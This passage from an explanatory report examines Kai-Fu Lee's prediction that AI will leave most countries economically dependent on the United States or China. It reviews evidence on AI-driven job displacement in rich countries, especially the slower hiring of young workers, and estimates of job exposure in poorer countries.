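# Automation of jobs by AI and the claim that the world will divide into AI-rich and dependent states

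## The claim that AI will make most countries dependent on a few

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human judgement, such as answering a customer's question, reading an X-ray or writing a computer program. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable systems and sell access to everyone else. Economists, governments and development agencies disagree about how this will affect the countries that buy access. AI may give them cheap expertise and help the poorer ones catch up, or the income may go mainly to the countries where the companies are based, while jobs are lost everywhere.

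Kai-Fu Lee is a computer scientist who ran Google's business in China and then founded Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing venture-capital firm. In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2017 article for the New York Times, he argued that AI would destroy jobs in every country, that most of the profits would go to the United States and China, and that other countries would end up living on subsidies from one of the two.

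Here, an AI-rich state is one whose firms own a large share of the leading models, chips or data centres and receive the income from them. A dependent state relies on foreign AI that it could not replace quickly and that the supplier would lose little by withholding. In Lee's stronger sense, a dependent state also lives on the supplier's subsidies.

### Lee's argument

The 2017 article breaks down into four premises and a conclusion that Lee drew from them.

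1. AI removes jobs on a wide scale without creating equivalent ones. Lee's list began with bank tellers, telemarketers, paralegals and radiologists, and went on to drivers and factory workers once AI could control machines. The Industrial Revolution had replaced artisans' jobs with assembly-line jobs. Lee expected no such exchange this time.
2. Most of the profits go to American and Chinese firms. More data makes a better product, and a better product collects more data. The data attract talented engineers, who improve the product again. Lee thought that both countries already had enough talent, customers and data to set this circle going.
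3. Other countries cannot tax those profits, because they have too few successful AI companies of their own.
4. Large populations become a liability. A growing workforce had helped China and India, but in the age of AI, Lee wrote, it would consist mostly of displaced workers.
5. So these countries negotiate with whichever of the two supplies most of their AI. They take welfare subsidies, and in return they let its companies go on profiting from their users. Lee's phrase for such a country was "economic dependent".

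Lee's worry about other countries came from his remedy for job loss at home. He wanted governments to tax AI companies heavily and pay a basic income to people in need, on condition that they retrain or do voluntary work, such as taking an elderly person to the doctor. He thought the United States and China could afford this, but a country whose AI companies were all foreign would have the same unemployed workers and no AI companies of its own to tax. Lee did not explain in the article why such a country could not tax foreign companies on their local sales, and he did not estimate the cost of the subsidies.

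The conclusion depends on nearly all of the premises. If people keep their jobs or find new ones, there is no welfare bill for a foreign power to pay. Even if people lose their jobs, other countries can pay the bill themselves if enough of the profit reaches their treasuries.

### The AI Lee had in mind, and the AI of 2026

Lee was writing about narrow AI, which learns to do one task from a large amount of data about it. His example was a lender's software that studies loan histories to decide whether to give an applicant a loan. He thought general AI, able to reason across many subjects, might be hundreds of years away, if it ever came. The circle of data and products applies well to narrow AI, because a company that makes 30 million loans a year can learn from who repays, while a new rival has no such records.

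The leading systems of late 2026 are far less specialised. A single model can translate a contract, write software and prove new theorems. When it works as an agent, taking a goal and carrying out the steps on its own, it often finishes programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Basic terms

*Exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A bookkeeper who spends most of the week entering invoices has high exposure, while a roofer has little. Even with high exposure, the bookkeeper may keep the job for decades. *Displacement* is a fall in demand for people's work because AI does tasks they used to do, as when a phone company puts a chatbot on its help line and stops hiring agents. *Augmentation* is the use of AI to make workers more productive at tasks they still do. For example, a nurse reads scans with AI's help and so sees more patients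 in a morning. Lee wrote mostly about displacement.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* classifies AI as a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that the whole economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is another. It first lit homes and later powered refrigerators, which made it possible to sell frozen food in stores.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. Models lose this label quickly as better ones appear. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its internal numerical values, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt it. In *Open vs. closed AI models*, an interview with the consulting firm Capgemini, Lee compared using an open-weight model to buying a frozen pizza, adding your own toppings and finishing the baking at home. *Compute* is the processing power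 of the chips that train and run AI models.

The *AI value chain* is the series of stages that produce AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. When a student in Nairobi pays for a homework app, the app's maker pays a model company, which pays a data centre, which has paid for chips. How much of the student's money stays in Kenya depends on which of those firms are Kenyan.

*Economic rent* is income beyond what a supplier needs to stay in business, and it usually comes from market power or scarcity. The only café past airport security can charge double for a sandwich, and much of the extra is rent. Rent matters to Lee's argument because competition could remove it from AI. If rivals drove prices down to cost, AI companies would have little profit for any government to tax, and the people and firms that use AI would keep most of the benefit.

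### What Lee has said since

Nine months after the article, Lee (2018) used the best-known phrase in *We Are Here To Create*, an interview with the website Edge. He said that some countries might have "no choice but to become a vassal state" to the United States or China. Speaking as such a country, he described the deal as "You got my data, I will do what you want", in exchange for the larger power's help in feeding the poor.

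Lee gave another reason for pessimism in that interview. Robots would do the factory work, so poor countries could no longer follow China's route from cheap labour to wealth. On tax, he said that Europe was collecting money from American companies through antitrust cases, but dismissed this as unsustainable. In the 2017 article he had foreseen only one option for countries that wanted to avoid mass poverty. In the interview he allowed for another outcome, in which a government fails to control poverty and unrest and the country slides into anarchy or becomes another North Korea.

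The Economist turned Lee's vassal remark into a forecast of a "neo-imperial order". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quoted both versions in *Vassals vs. Rivals* (2023) and objected that the competition looked less two-sided than Lee had described. Lee's 2018 book, *AI Superpowers*, had also described a two-country competition. In a passage quoted by The Wire China, he predicted "winner-take-all economics" and an unprecedented concentration of wealth in a few Chinese and American companies.

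Lee has grown more pessimistic about jobs. In 2019 he predicted that AI could displace about 40% of the world's jobs within 15 years. On December 2, 2026, he told a conference in Macau that 40% was now "a very conservative estimate", as Ganglani reported in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (2026). He also now counts brainstorming and strategy among the tasks most at risk, though in 2017 he thought AI was poorly suited to creativity and planning.

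He has narrowed his position on tax without saying so. In the 2017 article, he wrote that only the United States and China could fund welfare from AI profits. In Macau, he said that taxing AI wealth and passing it to displaced workers could work "for most countries", except poor ones, which "probably will not have the AI tycoons to tax".

Lee has changed his mind most about access to the technology. The large language models behind today's chatbots learn mainly from text on the public internet, so having many users gives a company less of a head start in training them. Lee accepted this in a Stanford talk, *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025), and limited China's data advantage to apps that learn from their users' behaviour. He now describes a different circle, in which businesses pay for the best American tools and the revenue buys the compute to make better models.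 Chinese companies, by contrast, give open-weight models away. Lee puts these just six to 12 months behind the leading American models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*.

His advice to almost every country outside the two is therefore to take an open model and train it further on its own language, values and laws. He told Capgemini that this costs a few million dollars, compared with a few hundred million to build a model from scratch. He expects closed models to earn most of the profit and open ones to reach most of the people, as happened with the iPhone and Android. Lee has a commercial interest in this advice, since his company 01.AI sells AI systems to businesses. The advice also addresses only part of his earlier worry. A country that runs its own copy of a model has less to fear from a supplier, but it still doesn't gain wealthy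 business owners it can tax.

### Three claims that often pass for one

Warnings about an AI divide can refer to a widening gap in income, to reliance on foreign technology, or to subsidised dependence. These can occur separately. A country could import all of its AI and still grow faster than the exporter, narrowing the income gap between them. Another could fall behind without relying on anyone, by failing to adopt AI.

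The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warns chiefly of the income gap between countries. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* defines its title as a potential period of rising inequality between countries, caused by some of them adopting AI more slowly and being more vulnerable to its harms, including job disruption. Many poorer countries had been gaining on richer ones for half a century, and UNDP fears that AI could undo this. It places the cause mostly inside each country, in skills, internet connections, compute and regulation. "The central fault line in the AI era is capability," said Philip Schellekens, its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, in UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025). This diagnosis is more hopeful than Lee's, because a government can train its people but can't easily create a company like Google. UNDP says that divergence is not inevitable.

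The White House has looked at the same gap from the position of a country in the lead. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence, the first being the period in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The paper gives no firm forecast and sets aside AI that could do every human task. It treats the lead as something to be won, and ends with the administration's plans for "American AI dominance", to be reached partly through technology exports. Dominance through exports would mean that other countries rely on American technology, but the paper does not discuss the disadvantages this might have for them.

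The World Bank is the most optimistic of the four. In the foreword to its report, chief economist Indermit Gill writes that AI has thrown developing economies "a lifeline", because it can give millions of people scarce medical, legal or farming knowledge by text message or phone call. Gill also warns that AI could deepen dependence on foreign technology and force poorer countries to choose between the rival systems of the great powers. He recommends buying models and cloud services from several countries and making sure that a government can swap one for another without rebuilding everything.

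According to the World Bank, the concentration of AI development creates a risk of dependence, but it also lets a poor country customise a model on which somebody else has spent billions. The Bank's greatest fear is that countries will adopt AI late. It advises most of them to adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local languages and institutions, and to build frontier models later, if at all.

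Only Lee's claim includes subsidised dependence. That would require the income gap and the reliance to coincide with mass unemployment, and a foreign government to be willing to pay.

### What evidence would bear on each premise

Payroll records could establish displacement by showing that employment falls in highly exposed occupations compared with others. Lee also claimed that no equivalent jobs would appear, and testing that requires data on total employment and on the pay of people who change occupation. These measures can differ widely. In a McKinsey Global Institute projection that Ganglani cites, roughly 36 million American jobs are displaced by 2035 and about 41 million are created, but only about one displaced worker in seven finds a smooth path to a new job. Exposure scores cannot settle the question because they are the same whether AI replaces bookkeepers or helps them work faster.

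Earnings at each stage of the value chain, sorted by the owners' country, would show how concentrated the profits are. Model rankings are a poor substitute, because a company can top them and lose money. If prices fall steeply while open-weight models stay close to the frontier, users are probably getting much of the gain. Lee also expected large profits for companies that merely adopt AI. Many of those companies are neither American nor Chinese, so the profits they keep should be counted too.

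Whether other countries can tax AI profits depends on power as well as law. Governments' past attempts to tax foreign digital companies show how much money the taxes raised, who bore the cost, and whether the companies' home governments retaliated.

The claim about population depends heavily on the claim about jobs, because Lee's reason for it is that the extra people would be out of work. It can be tested separately by checking whether low wages still bring factories and outsourced office work to populous poor countries, as they did to China and India.

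Subsidised dependence would be documented in agreements under which one state helps to fund another's welfare budget and gets access for its AI companies in return. Reliance without such agreements is harder to detect. The signs are in supplier contracts, how long a bank or a ministry would need to change suppliers, and whether any supplier has threatened to cut a customer off. A lack of subsidy agreements would be only weak evidence against Lee while most people still have work, because he expected the bargain to follow mass unemployment.

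## Job displacement in rich countries: how it works and what the data show

Lee's first premise was that AI would eliminate jobs on a wide scale without creating equivalent ones. If that is happening, the effects should appear in the United States among the first places. The European Central Bank says in *AI and the US Labour Market* that it has some of the most advanced early adopters of AI and a fairly flexible labour market, in which employers can change staffing quickly. Researchers in several other rich countries have looked for the same effects in population registers, surveys and job advertisements.

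### How automation removes and creates work

Economists usually study automation task by task. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases late payers and explains the accounts to the owner. Software may take over only the invoices. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out an influential version of this approach in 2019. Australia's employment department, DEWR, uses it in *AI and employment in Australia* (2026) to separate three effects that a new technology can have on work.

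Displacement lowers demand for people's work. The *productivity effect* is the rise in demand for the tasks people still do when automation lets a firm produce more per hour of work. *Reinstatement* is the creation of new tasks at which people have an advantage over machines. According to DEWR, most Americans work in jobs that did not exist in 1940.

Suppose wages are two-thirds of a translation agency's costs, and AI that costs almost nothing cuts the labour in each translated page by 30%. Each page then becomes 20% cheaper to produce. Competition pushes the price down by the same 20%, and customers order more pages. The size of the increase depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%.

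With an elasticity of 1, sales rise to 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times their old level. Each page takes 0.7 times the old amount of labour, so the agency needs 0.7 × 1.25 = 87.5% of the translators it had. With an elasticity of 2, sales rise to 1 ÷ 0.8² = 1.56 times the old level, and employment rises to about 109%. The break-even elasticity is about 1.6. Above that, the agency employs more translators than before, even though software does part of their work.

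The price elasticity of demand varies a lot between products. A household files one tax return a year however cheap accountants become, but a company might order far more software if the price dropped. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review of the evidence from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), gives a hint of this. Software development is among the occupations most exposed to AI, yet over the past year online job postings for developers grew faster than postings for other occupations.

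Employment also depends on who keeps the saving. If half of it goes to the AI supplier in fees, the agency can cut its price by only 10%, and customers order fewer extra pages.

| Elasticity of demand | Employment if the price falls 20% | Employment if the price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 74% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 78% |
| 2 | 109% | 86% |
| 3 | 137% | 96% |

So Lee's premise about profits affects his premise about jobs. The more of the saving AI companies keep, the less their customers can cut prices, and the fewer jobs those price cuts will create.

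Some of the jobs may also appear in other industries. When the elasticity is below 1, customers spend less on translation in total and can spend the savings on something else, such as restaurant meals, which take labour to provide. A laid-off translator may not want to wait tables, or may earn less doing it, but total employment could stay the same. Job losses in one occupation are therefore weak evidence of job losses across the whole economy.

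Theory does not settle whether the overall effect is positive or negative, and forecasts differ widely. DEWR contrasts two of them. Acemoglu expects AI to heavily affect only 5% of jobs over ten years, while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

### Total employment has held up

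So far, American workers exposed to AI have not, as a whole, fared worse than other workers. SIEPR compared unemployment rates across occupations from 2022 to 2026 and found that the rate rose by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. This looks like a general weakening of the job market.

Australia's unemployment rate was 4.2% in February 2026, lower than at any time in the decade before COVID. DEWR also found that the mix of occupations had been changing more slowly since late 2022. It would be changing unusually fast if AI were pushing many people out of some jobs and into others. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI.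 Canada's unemployment rate then fell to 6.4% in November 2026, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026).

The technology industry is an exception. France's statistics office, INSEE, noted in *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (March 2026) that employment in IT activities was falling in both France and the United States. American employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly than before, according to SIEPR. Both can be true because many programmers work outside the IT industry, for banks, hospitals and shops.

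In the US Census Bureau's business survey, about 20% of firms use AI and only 5% report any effect on employment, split equally between gains and losses. SIEPR also cites a study in which firms that adopted business AI tools increased their employment by 10% over the next two years. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because growing companies have more money and more reason to buy new software.

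Companies that announce layoffs increasingly blame AI. SIEPR is sceptical of many of these announcements and suggests that some firms are freeing up cash to invest in AI or shedding staff they hired too eagerly during the pandemic.

Surveys of European firms have found different expectations about employment. In a euro-area survey that the Banque de France (2026) analysed, heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services tended to expect faster employment growth. Genre and Parpais, also at the Banque de France, used a survey of about 7,000 French firms from early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees already used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. These firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

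### The gap among young Americans

National totals can hide falling employment in a small group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such declines in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed full-time staff at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million people each month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over each task, and divided them into fifths.

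Across all ages, they found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with their employment in other jobs.

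The 19% figure measures how far employment of young people in exposed work fell behind that of young people in other work, not the share who lost their jobs. For every 100 young people in each group at the start, there were 89 in exposed work and 110 in other work by the end, and 89 is 19% less than 110. About half of that gap comes from the fall in exposed work and the other half from growth in other work. The gap would also have been 19% if the exposed group had stayed at 100 while the other grew to 123.

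The gap has widened since July 2025, when it was 15% by the same measure. Experienced workers show no similar pattern. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use AI, drawing on Anthropic's data about whether users of its model Claude hand over a task or work on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. In occupations where users mostly work with the model, young people's employment did not fall consistently, and such use was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. The task model would predict this pattern if AI were displacing some workers and augmenting others.

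Beginners may be easier to replace because much of what they know comes from textbooks and written procedures, which language models learn well. A senior nurse or lawyer also knows many things that nobody has written down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that entry-level jobs grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on formal knowledge, though this pattern was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for education.

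An AI tool can make beginners more productive and still reduce the hours of work an employer needs from them. In a call-centre study that SIEPR describes, an AI assistant helped new and less skilled staff resolve 30% more problems an hour but didn't help the most skilled. Higher productivity could make beginners more attractive to hire, but a company gets roughly the same number of complaints however cheaply it answers them. If beginners handle 30% more calls an hour and the number of calls doesn't change, the company needs about 23% fewer hours of their work.

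### How much of the gap comes from AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth. They found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. They also tested several rival explanations. Leaving out computer occupations made almost no difference to the estimate, nor did adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Adjusting for remote work reduced it only slightly. They do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, or any particular share of it.

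Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation had a much larger effect. It halved the estimate, from 18 points to 9, and left it only marginally significant. In another version of the sample, which followed firms from 2021 instead of 2018, the same adjustment reduced the estimate from 19 points to 6, and it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

If young graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. But if AI is hitting graduate jobs because it is good at what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The two explanations are hard to separate because more exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% college graduates. However, even in occupations with few graduates,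 employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which counts against education as the full explanation.

Another problem is that the groups were already moving apart before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and waiters could not. Their position relative to the least exposed jobs improved by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, which returned exposed occupations to roughly their old position by November 2022, may be only the end of the pandemic boom. A return to normal would not explain the further fall of about 17 points over more than three years.

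ADP's clients may also be unusual, since the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. For 2022 to 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources matched closely for professional, information and financial services, where both showed gaps of more than 20 points. They differed most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey account for part of the difference, but young people may also be finding exposed work at smaller or newer firms outside ADP's sample.

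The 19% gap is therefore a poor measure of AI's effect on young Americans in general. The evidence for a decline is strongest in white-collar industries, where two independent sources show one.

### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

In studies from several countries, young people are having trouble getting hired, while those who already have jobs mostly keep them. In the ADP data, young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022. Their rate of leaving fell at least as much as that of young workers in other occupations, so the whole employment gap between the two groups came from hiring. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also found that employment declined only among the young, mainly because fewer people, such as new graduates, moved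 straight into work from outside the workforce. They concluded that AI had raised total unemployment only slightly, if at all.

Some of the newest evidence comes from France. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examines hiring into permanent jobs. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports the figures for people aged 21 to 29. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer young people hired each year in the exposed occupations. Departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed.

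Hiring can fall sharply with little change in the number of employees if fewer people also leave. Suppose an insurer used to hire 100 young people a year while another 100 left. If hiring and departures fell by as much as in the French data, it would hire 72 and 77 would leave. Its workforce would shrink by only five, but 28 fewer young people would be hired. This helps explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

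An Irish government report quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs* also concluded that employers had adjusted to AI mainly through hiring. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found tentative signs of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees.

A hiring slowdown is gentler than mass dismissal, but it still displaces workers if AI does the work they would have been hired to do. It is also harder to see in unemployment figures, because someone who stays at university after failing to find a job may not count as unemployed. Even so, unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, which SIEPR says is 1.6 points higher than three years earlier.

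### Interest rates as a rival explanation

Central banks began raising interest rates shortly before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. The US Federal Reserve started in March that year and Sweden's Riksbank in April. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand, so firms hire less, and people looking for a first job suffer most.

In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI caused the fall in Swedish job vacancies. Interest rates began to rise seven months before ChatGPT's release, so if AI were the cause, exposed occupations should have started to fall behind only after the release. In 4.6 million job advertisements, they found that advertisements for the most exposed occupations dropped by about 12% relative to others once rates began to rise. The further drop after ChatGPT's release was about 6% and not statistically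 significant. This result is less solid than it looks, because more of the fall came after ChatGPT's release when they used an American measure of exposure instead of their own.

SIEPR cites two American papers that also found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve's first interest rate increase and before ChatGPT's release. The AI of 2022 was also probably too limited to have had much effect on hiring. An earlier version of the Stanford paper that adjusted for more of these other possible causes found no notable decline among entry-level workers until 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them.

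Interest rates are a weaker explanation for what happened next. They stabilised and then fell, but the American gap kept widening through June 2026. A plausible reading is that interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom started the decline in hiring, and that AI has since become one reason it continues for beginners in exposed jobs.

In Canada, AI seems to explain less. A Statistics Canada study from November 2026 suggested that AI was not necessarily to blame for young people's difficulty finding work, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's young workers, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring rather than job loss. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people had a harder time getting hired in jobs highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones,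 but it dates the rise in unemployment risk for workers in highly exposed jobs to 2019, well before ChatGPT.

### Comparing people who work for the same employer

Higher interest rates hurt a property developer more than a pharmacy. If the developer also employs more young people in exposed jobs, anyone who simply compares the two will attribute the effect of borrowing costs to AI. Lodefalk and colleagues dealt with this by comparing groups of workers within the same employer in the same month. If a company cuts all of its hiring by a tenth, this method shows no effect, because it detects a change only when exposed jobs shrink relative to the company's other jobs.

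They applied it to Swedish register data, which cover every employee in the country and so avoid the problem of unusual clients. By early 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen 5.5% relative to less exposed jobs. Among those aged 26 to 30 it had fallen 4.9%, and among those over 50 it had risen 1.3%. The decline among the youngest began slowly and sped up from 2024.

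The Swedish effect is far smaller than the American 19%, but the two are hard to compare. The Swedish figures stop more than a year earlier, and the American figure is not adjusted for what happened at each firm. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar comparison within firms, they again found signs of decline among the young. But these estimates were imprecise for some samples and changed when the researchers improved their data processing. The researchers no longer use them as their headline result.

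Sweden's results also have weaknesses. The groups were already on different trends before ChatGPT, but the trend for the youngest workers was upward, so it cannot explain their later fall. Swedish law also protects long-serving employees when a company cuts jobs, so newcomers could bear more of the losses whatever the cause. The finding hardest to reconcile with Sweden's comes from Finland. Lodefalk and colleagues report that the economists Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen used the same kind of within-employer comparison there and found no effect on young workers.

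Most of these studies measure only how exposed a worker's occupation is to AI, without data on whether anyone at the company uses it. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked data on workers' actual AI use to their employers. According to SIEPR, they found that AI changed people's tasks and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. DEWR cites a 2026 version of the paper that still found no significant fall in employment in exposed occupations. Lodefalk and colleagues regard this as compatible with their own result, since employers can keep their existing staff and still hire fewer newcomers.

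Comparisons between groups of workers within a firm don't capture jobs lost when the whole firm closes. For example, if clients start translating their own documents with AI and a translation agency closes, its more exposed workers lose their jobs along with everyone else, so the comparison shows no difference between groups.

### Which jobs count as exposed

Researchers also disagree about which jobs AI threatens. The Swedish index ranks authors, statisticians, mathematicians and economists as the most exposed. The scores DEWR uses put filing clerks, keyboard operators and telemarketers near the top. The French list includes both clerical and professional jobs, such as word-processing operators, translators, journalists and managers of economic studies.

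Between November 2022 and February 2026, Australian employment grew by 5.6% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth, according to DEWR. Calculated as in the Stanford study, the gap is less than 4%, though this figure covers workers of all ages. DEWR also modelled quarterly employment in 355 occupations back to 2015 to see whether exposed jobs had departed from their earlier trends. In an occupation one standard deviation above average in exposure, employment was about 2% lower than its earlier trend implied.

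The effect was no longer statistically significant when DEWR tried two other measures of exposure, or when it left the COVID period out of the earlier trend. Clerical jobs' share of employment had also been falling for years before ChatGPT, and has kept falling at about the same rate. Some of the apparent effect of AI may therefore be part of the long decline in filing and typing work.

Young Australians have not followed the American pattern. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 20 to 24 has grown slightly faster than employment of older people, and the share of young graduates in degree-level jobs has risen. These figures cover all young workers, so a strong national job market could easily hide a decline in a few occupations. DEWR also cites Australian research that found some signs of lower hiring among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI.

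### Lee's first premise after four years of ChatGPT

By mid-2026, rich countries had not lost jobs on the scale Lee predicted. The best-supported effect is a decline in the hiring of young people into some white-collar jobs, most clearly in the United States, France and Sweden. AI probably explains part of this decline, but how large a part is uncertain, because one reasonable adjustment halves the American estimate and Finland has had no such decline.

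Lee also said that no equivalent jobs would appear, but there is little evidence on this. Among young workers in the ADP sample, losses in exposed occupations alone would have reduced total employment by about 6%, but growth in other occupations offset most of this, and the total fell by only 2%. The new jobs may not have gone to the people who lost out in exposed occupations, and the figures don't show whether a graduate who once would have become a programmer is happy with the job they found instead. Lodefalk and colleagues also did not follow workers who moved to other occupations.

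The evidence also describes an earlier stage of the technology. The Swedish employment figures end in early 2025, the French figures in March 2026 and the American ones in June 2026. For most of that time, workers mainly used AI as an assistant. Employers have had little time to reorganise around agents that can finish a day's programming on their own. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from France's treasury (DG Trésor), says studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because adoption is limited and the period covered is short. According to SIEPR, most American firms that use AI confine it to one or two parts of the business or use it infrequently.

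Nor can the small effects of AI so far simply be scaled up. Return to the translation agency, with wages at two-thirds of its costs, nearly free AI and an elasticity of 2. When AI cuts the labour per page by 30%, employment rises to 109% of its old level. At 50% it reaches about 113%. At 75% it is back where it started, and at 90% it has fallen to 63%. Each further saving lowers the price and brings in more customers, but eventually there is so little human work left in each page that the extra orders can't make up for it. An industry could hire steadily through the early years of AI and then shed more than 40% of its staff, with no change in how customers respond to prices. (If AI could do every task, the argument would change again, because even new kinds of work might go to machines.)

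Agents could also make the effects harder to measure. Nearly all of these studies compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, and the Stanford exposure scores come from GPT-4, released in 2023. If agents start doing work with low exposure scores, employment will fall in the comparison group too. The gap between the groups could then stop growing, or shrink, while job losses spread. Total employment and dismissals of experienced workers would be better warning signs.

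## Jobs in poorer countries and the loss of outsourced work

In most of the world, few people do the kind of office work in which American, French and Swedish employers have cut back on hiring beginners. In August, the World Bank (2026) estimated that generative AI could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It also estimated that AI could make workers more productive in 16.2% of jobs in the poorer group and 18.7% in the richer one, a much smaller gap. In poorer countries, then, AI could help workers in more than three jobs for every one it could automate, compared with about 1.3 in rich countries.

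These figures measure exposure and don't forecast job losses. They draw on *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency.

In the foreword to the World Bank report, Indermit Gill makes a much starker comparison, writing that AI could automate less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies and more than a third in high-income ones. He doesn't define either figure. The first fits the 4.5% estimate for automation, but the second can't refer to automation alone, since the same report puts that at 14.2%. It is close to the 32.9% of jobs that AI could either automate or improve, and to an earlier ILO estimate of 34% for total exposure in high-income countries. Gill therefore seems to compare automation in poorer countries with total exposure in rich ones. Under consistent definitions,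 AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in developing economies and 14.2% in high-income ones, or either automate or improve 20.7% and 32.9% respectively.

### Why fewer jobs are exposed

The ILO bases its exposure scores on nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. Researchers combined a survey of 1,640 workers with experts' judgement and AI modelling to score how far generative AI could automate each task. They treat an occupation as open to automation if almost all of its tasks score high, as in much clerical work. If the scores vary widely, as they do for psychologists and office managers, they treat the occupation as open to augmentation, meaning AI could do some of the work while a person does the rest.

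Gmyrek and colleagues applied the scores to 135 countries that together have about two-thirds of the world's workers. They estimated that roughly 8% of jobs in these countries were open to automation and 17% to augmentation.

The jobs most open to automation are scarce in poor countries. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves, according to the World Bank. Most of these businesses are farms, shops, restaurants and the like. Someone who grows vegetables and sells them at a roadside stall has no clerical staff whose work could be automated. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) compared 141 countries and found a similar pattern, with Europe and Central Asia 50% more exposed than Sub-Saharan Africa.

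People with the same job title do different work in different countries. A clerk in Singapore may spend the day updating a database, while a clerk in Ghana carries paper files between offices. Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in poorer countries used computers less and did less analysis, even in highly exposed occupations. After they adjusted for these differences, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped in the exposure rankings, while Japan and Singapore rose. *Workers' Exposure to Artificial Intelligence Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2026) also attributes poorer countries' lower exposure largely to differences within occupations.

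The 4.5% estimate may therefore be too high, at least for AI that works through a computer. But many of the surveys from developing countries date from 2012 to 2016, and offices there have probably bought a lot of computers since. As these offices digitise, it will become easier for AI to help their staff and to replace them.

Exposure will also rise as AI improves. In one World Bank scenario, moderate progress brings total exposure in low- and middle-income countries to 25% of employment by 2035. If AI can also do routine manual work, the figure passes 50%, because most people there do that kind of work.

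### Who has an internet connection

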